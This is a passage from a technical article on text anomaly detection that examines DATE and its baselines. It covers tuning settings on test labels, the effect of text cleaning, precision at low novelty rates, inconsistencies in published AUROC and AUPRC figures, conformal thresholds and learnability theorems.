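Picking the best row for each column after seeing the labels gives an average of 90.3, compared with an expected 75.5 for picking a row at random. The gap is partly artificial, because three of the columns contain anomalies made with an alteration that is also in the rows. But the gap is similar in the last column, where the anomalies are real objects of another class. The best row there scores 86.3, and the average is 72.5.

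A poor choice can also be worse than not altering the images at all. In one experiment, aeroplanes were the normal class and the detector trained on rotated aeroplanes as artificial anomalies. Adding the rotated images raised its average AUROC but made it worse at detecting cars and trucks, which were relatively easy to detect without rotation.

These experiments used images, so they don't measure how much the choice of corruption matters for text, but the same mechanism could apply. DATE's random replacement words look more like garbled text or spam than like a well-written court report, so a test made mostly of spam would favor random replacement.

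Using test labels to choose a detector's settings can inflate its score, as results for CVDD, a rival to DATE, show. CVDD measures a text's distance from a few learned themes and normally averages over all of them. Manolache's thesis, *Deep Anomaly Detection in Text*, reprints results for a version that uses only the theme with the best test result. On 20 Newsgroups, this raises CVDD's average score from 69.7 to 82.3, almost level with DATE's 83.2. The thesis rightly leaves this version out of its main comparison because it depends on the test labels.

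Manolache and colleagues chose the other settings of DATE's baselines by test results, separately for each class. This seems to have helped the baselines very little on 20 Newsgroups. The same CVDD configuration was best for all six subjects, so using one configuration for all subjects would have given the same average. Among the six one-class SVM configurations reprinted in the thesis, choosing the best for each subject gives an average of 73.4, compared with 73.1 for the best single configuration.

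The effect can be larger when there are more settings to choose from. Bejan and colleagues tried 24 combinations for the one-class SVM, using three kernels, four values of another setting and two sets of word vectors. If all 24 were equally good and their results varied independently by chance with a standard deviation of two points, the best would look about four points better than it was.

DATE's settings were also chosen with knowledge of test results, since the AG News ablation compares them by AUROC on the same four topics used for the main result. This matters most for the anomaly score, because the formulas gave very different results and familiar text alone would not have shown which to use.

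Two methods choose settings without labels. In *DSV*, Yoo and colleagues use unlabelled test data to estimate how well the artificial anomalies match the real ones, and keep the settings with the best match. They report better choices than a range of other selection methods on 21 tasks. *Self-Tuning Self-Supervised Image Anomaly Detection* (2023) also compares altered training images with unlabelled data, but uses the comparison to adjust the alteration during training. It reports good results on 41 tasks. Both methods need unlabelled data that already contain some anomalies. If only one item in a thousand is novel, a sample of incoming news may contain too few novel items for the comparison.

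A simpler option for the sports owner is to tune on some kinds of novel text and test on others. For example, the owner could choose settings using recipes and advertisements, and keep court reports for the final test. The result would show whether the settings work on a kind of novel text that was not used to choose them.

### What text cleaning removes

Cleaning can decide the result before training starts. The cleaning of 20 Newsgroups in DATE's experiments went beyond punctuation, numbers and common words. According to the thesis, it kept only words of more than three letters. Here is what that does to two sentences:

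| Original | After cleaning |
|---|---|
| They were sent off in the 12th minute. | sent minute |
| They was sent off in 12th minute | sent minute |

No detector can find the grammatical errors in the second sentence once cleaning has made the two sentences identical. Cleaning also removes an author's habits with commas, contractions and small words. A good result on cleaned text is therefore evidence that a detector can recognize changes of subject, but little evidence that it can recognize changes of grammar or style.

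*NLP-ADBench* keeps capitals, common words and essential punctuation, so its texts are closer to ordinary prose. But it removes web addresses, which are a useful sign of spam. It also deletes texts that have become identical after cleaning, which is good practice because a test text that also appears in the training data makes detection look easier than it is. The owner should clean the test texts exactly as the running system will clean incoming ones, and remove duplicates before splitting the archive.

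### How many alarms are right

An editor who receives the flagged items cares mostly about precision, the share of alarms that are right. If π is the share of novel texts in the stream, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

The table applies this to 10,000 items and a detector that catches 80% of novel texts and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones.

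| Novel texts in the stream | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 | 500 | 2% |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 75% | 6,000 | 125 | 98% |

The last row has the same share of novel texts as DATE's test on AG News. A detector that looks almost flawless on that mix would be wrong in six out of seven alarms in a stream with 1% novel text. To make half the alarms right in that stream, at the same detection rate, the owner would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.8%.

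AUPRC summarises precision over all thresholds. It is the average of the precision at each novel text when the texts are sorted from highest to lowest anomaly score. If three novel court reports score 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30 and three familiar sports reports score 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10, the precision is 1 at the first two court reports and 3/4 at the third, so the AUPRC is 91.7%. With ten copies of each sports report, the precision at the third court report would fall to 3/13 and the AUPRC to 74.4%, but the AUROC would stay at 88.9%.

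Guessing gives an AUPRC about equal to the share of test examples in the class being detected, so an AUPRC means little without that share. In the thesis's fan-fiction experiment, after training on a single article by one author, DATE had an AUPRC of 95.5 for detecting other authors' articles. Guessing would have scored about 94.7, because there were 18 other authors and they wrote about 94.7% of the test articles. DATE's AUROC was 53.1, barely better than guessing, and its AUPRC for detecting the familiar author's articles was 12.3.

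The share of outliers in the test may also differ from the share a paper gives for the dataset. *NLP-ADBench* lists its text-message collection as 3.3% spam, with 154 spam messages and 4,518 ordinary ones. All the spam goes into the test, but 70% of the ordinary messages go into training, so the test has about 1,509 messages and 10.2% of them are spam. Random guessing would therefore get an AUPRC of about 10.2 on this test, where DATE gets 61.1. If 60% of the alarms at some threshold are correct in the test, only about 31% would be correct at the original share of 3.3%.

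### Checking the published figures

Several of the figures published for DATE and the methods it is compared with disagree, some because they use different baselines. On 20 Newsgroups, the DATE paper claims a gain of 13.5 points over CVDD, while the thesis claims a gain of 4.7 points over mSVDD. According to the thesis's own table, the gain over mSVDD should be 5.1 points.

DATE's lead over the one-class SVM is also smaller than it looks. The DATE paper gives the SVM an average of 71.6 and describes this as using the best configuration for each class, but its six figures for the SVM match a single configuration in the results that the thesis reprints. Using the actual best configuration for each class raises the SVM's average to 73.4 and cuts DATE's lead from 11.7 points to 9.8.

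CVDD's results are harder to reconcile. The method averages 69.7 on 20 Newsgroups in the DATE paper but 55.6 in the benchmark by Bejan and colleagues, and its average on AG News drops from 83.1 to 69.9. DATE's figures are identical in the two papers, so its lead over CVDD on 20 Newsgroups grows from 13.5 points to 27.6. Bejan and colleagues don't explain the drop. Differences in text cleaning or training may be responsible, but until someone finds the cause, the higher CVDD figures are the fairer comparison.

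According to the benchmark's text, DATE has the best AUROC on six of the seven datasets, but in the table it is best on five, all except metaphors and book authors. The text may well be right, because several of the author results in the table are probably printing errors.

A formula shows how many of them are impossible, since AUROC and AUPRC constrain each other. For a given AUROC, the AUPRC is highest when some of the novel texts rank above every familiar text and the rest rank below every familiar text. With A as the AUROC, written as a fraction, and r as the number of familiar texts per novel one, this gives

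highest AUPRC = 1 − r ln((1 + r) / (A + r))

The author test has 100 familiar and 900 novel passages, so r is 1/9. With L. M. Montgomery as the familiar author, the printed AUROC of 61.5 allows an AUPRC of at most 95.3, but the paper gives 99.2. Six of DATE's ten author results fail this check. Solving the formula for A gives the lowest AUROC that fits each printed AUPRC:

| Familiar author | Printed AUROC | AUPRC, novel texts | Lowest AUROC that fits |
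|---|---|---|---|
| Charles Dickens | 35.1 | 98.5 | 86 |
| Agatha Christie | 55.2 | 99.2 | 92 |
| L. M. Montgomery | 61.5 | 99.2 | 92 |
| Edgar Allan Poe | 48.7 | 97.9 | 81 |
| Walter Scott | 11.0 | 94.6 | 57 |
| H. G. Wells | 11.8 | 94.1 | 54 |

If the AUPRC figures are correct, DATE's average over the ten authors is at least 79, not 55.2. That would put it slightly ahead of CVDD's 78.4 and make DATE the best on six datasets. DATE's overall average is also higher in the text (71.1) than in the table (67.4), and an author average of about 81 would account for the difference. This evidence is weaker, because the text's averages for the one-class SVM and the isolation forest don't match the table either.

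The benchmark also reports AUPRC for finding familiar texts and for finding novel ones, but the two seem to be swapped for the methods compared with DATE. When books about Canada are the familiar text, the isolation forest has an AUROC of 45.5 and a reported AUPRC of 85.4 for familiar texts. Only a tenth of the test texts are familiar, so the formula gives a maximum AUPRC of 50 for them at that AUROC. The 9.0 reported for novel texts would be plausible for familiar ones.

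The swap makes DATE look far worse than it is. In the summary for 20 Newsgroups, the one-class SVM appears to beat DATE at finding familiar texts, by 90.8 to 41.4. When the SVM's two labels are exchanged, DATE leads by 41.4 to 40.1 on familiar texts and by 96.0 to 90.8 on novel ones. The detailed tables can't be used to check this dataset, because they list DATE's AUROCs in both AUPRC columns. Bejan and colleagues have published their code, so rerunning it could show which figures are right.

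Another result in *NLP-ADBench* has a similar problem, besides the two doubtful ones for OpenAI's embeddings with LUNAR. On Yelp reviews, OpenAI's embeddings with ECOD have an AUROC of 59.8 and an AUPRC of 86.4, but the highest possible AUPRC at that AUROC is about 65. When a paper gives both measures, checking that they are compatible takes a minute and is worth doing before relying on the result.

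### Setting the threshold on familiar text

The sports detector needs a threshold, and the owner may have no novel texts to set it with. Held-out familiar texts are enough to control false alarms. The method is to rank a new item among n familiar items that the model didn't train on:

p = (1 + number of held-out items with at least the same anomaly score) / (n + 1)

Statisticians call this a conformal p-value. The detector's owner picks a tolerable false-alarm rate, such as 5%, and flags every item with a p-value of 0.05 or less.

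Suppose 19 held-out sports reports have these scores: 0.03, 0.04, 0.04, 0.05, 0.05, 0.06, 0.06, 0.07, 0.07, 0.08, 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13, 0.15, 0.17 and 0.21. Four new items arrive:

| New item | Score | Held-out items at least as high | p | Flagged at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match report | 0.09 | 8 | 0.45 | No |
| Court report in plain words | 0.16 | 2 | 0.15 | No |
| Cyclist's doping appeal | 0.24 | 0 | 0.05 | Yes |
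| Bankruptcy ruling | 0.30 | 0 | 0.05 | Yes |

If a new sports report comes from the same source as the 19 held-out ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when the reports are ranked by score. It therefore has at most a one-in-20 chance of scoring higher than all the others and raising a false alarm. This limit holds however the scores are distributed and however poor the model is, even if the detector assigns scores at random.

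For the same reason, the guarantee doesn't cover how often the method detects novel text. The method missed the plain court report and would miss every court report that scored below 0.21. Also, p is not the probability that an item is familiar. If 1% of texts are novel and the method detects 80% of them, 86% of alarms at the 5% level are false.

The 5% is also an average over possible sets of held-out items, so the true false-alarm rate for a particular set can be higher. With only 19 items, it has a 13.5% chance of exceeding 10%. With 999 items, it will usually lie between 3.6% and 6.4%. The number of items also limits how strict the threshold can be. Since p can't fall below 1/(n + 1), a false-alarm rate of 0.1% needs at least 999 items.

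The held-out items must resemble the text that will arrive later. If the owner used training items instead, their scores would probably be too low, because the model has already fitted them. The threshold would then also be too low, and the false-alarm rate would exceed 5%. Several versions of one story give less information about where to set the threshold than the same number of separate stories.

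Drift also breaks the guarantee. During the Olympics, a detector set up on league football may score 15% of genuine sports reports above the old threshold, which triples the false alarms. To detect this, the owner can check a random sample of recent items by hand each month and recompute p using only the genuine sports reports.

Contamination has the opposite effect. If ten of 1,000 held-out items are court reports with very high scores, they account for ten of the 50 items above a 5% threshold. This raises the threshold, so the false-alarm rate for sports reports drops to about 4%, but the detector also misses more novel texts. If 5% of the held-out items were court reports like these, the detector would hardly raise any alarms.

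### Why detection has no such guarantee

A detector that accepts 95% of familiar text will also accept any novel text that resembles the familiar text closely enough. For any such detector, some possible source produces only texts that the detector accepts. Theorists have asked whether an algorithm that learns only from familiar examples can approach the best possible error rate as the number of examples grows.

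Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that no algorithm can learn out-of-distribution detection for every pair of familiar and novel distributions. One obstacle is overlap. Suppose short notices such as "The hearing begins on Tuesday" make up 20% of the familiar text and 20% of the novel text, and everything else is easy to tell apart. If 10% of incoming texts are novel, accepting the notices as familiar misclassifies 2% of all texts, and rejecting them misclassifies 18%. If 90% are novel, the error rates swap. The training data are the same in both cases, so the algorithm cannot determine which rule is better.

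Detection can still fail after the overlap is removed. Suppose the archive has no reports on padel, a racket sport. Padel reports might be familiar texts that happen to be rare, or they might come from a source that the owner wants to reject. The archive fits both possibilities equally well. Fang and colleagues proved that detection can remain unlearnable without overlap when the algorithm chooses from a limited family of rules. They conclude that "we should not expect a universally working algorithm". *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024), a longer version adapted to the usual evaluation measures, again proves several impossibility results.

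The positive results require extra conditions. For fully connected neural networks and distributions that don't overlap, detection is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Text technically meets this condition because its vocabulary is fixed and its length is limited. But a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about 10⁵⁷³ possible texts of 128 tokens, so the result is of little practical use to someone with an archive of 10,000 items.

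*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthens the negative result and gives more useful conditions for learnability. Even without overlap between familiar and novel items, detection can be unlearnable for an algorithm that can use any rule and any number of examples. It becomes learnable if every novel item lies more than a known distance τ from every possible familiar item. The algorithm can then accept new items within τ of a training item and reject all others. This rule never accepts a novel item, and its false alarms become rarer as the training set grows. If the familiar items also lie within a bounded region, then for any chosen accuracy, a fixed number of examples is enough.

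This is close to what a nearest-neighbour detector does with embeddings, so the theorem helps to explain why such detectors work well when the embedding model places novel texts far from familiar ones. But the detector's owner doesn't know τ, and court reports from the same news agency may lie closer to some sports reports than those sports reports lie to one another. Covering the familiar region can also take an impractical number of training items when the space has many dimensions, since halving τ multiplies the number needed by roughly 2^d in d dimensions.

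Garov and Chaudhuri prove similar results under other assumptions. In one case, they assume that the familiar items have a probability density and fill a convex region, meaning one that contains everything between any two of its points. The algorithm can then accept everything that lies between training items. The region filled by a sports archive probably isn't convex, because an unfamiliar item, such as a report on a yacht club's lawsuit, could lie between the football stories and the sailing stories.

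These theorems rule out a guarantee that covers every kind of novelty, but they don't predict how a given detector will do on AG News or in the owner's stream. A test therefore gives the owner evidence about detection only for the kinds of novel text it includes and others that resemble them. When editors find a new kind that the detector missed, the owner should add examples of it to the next test.
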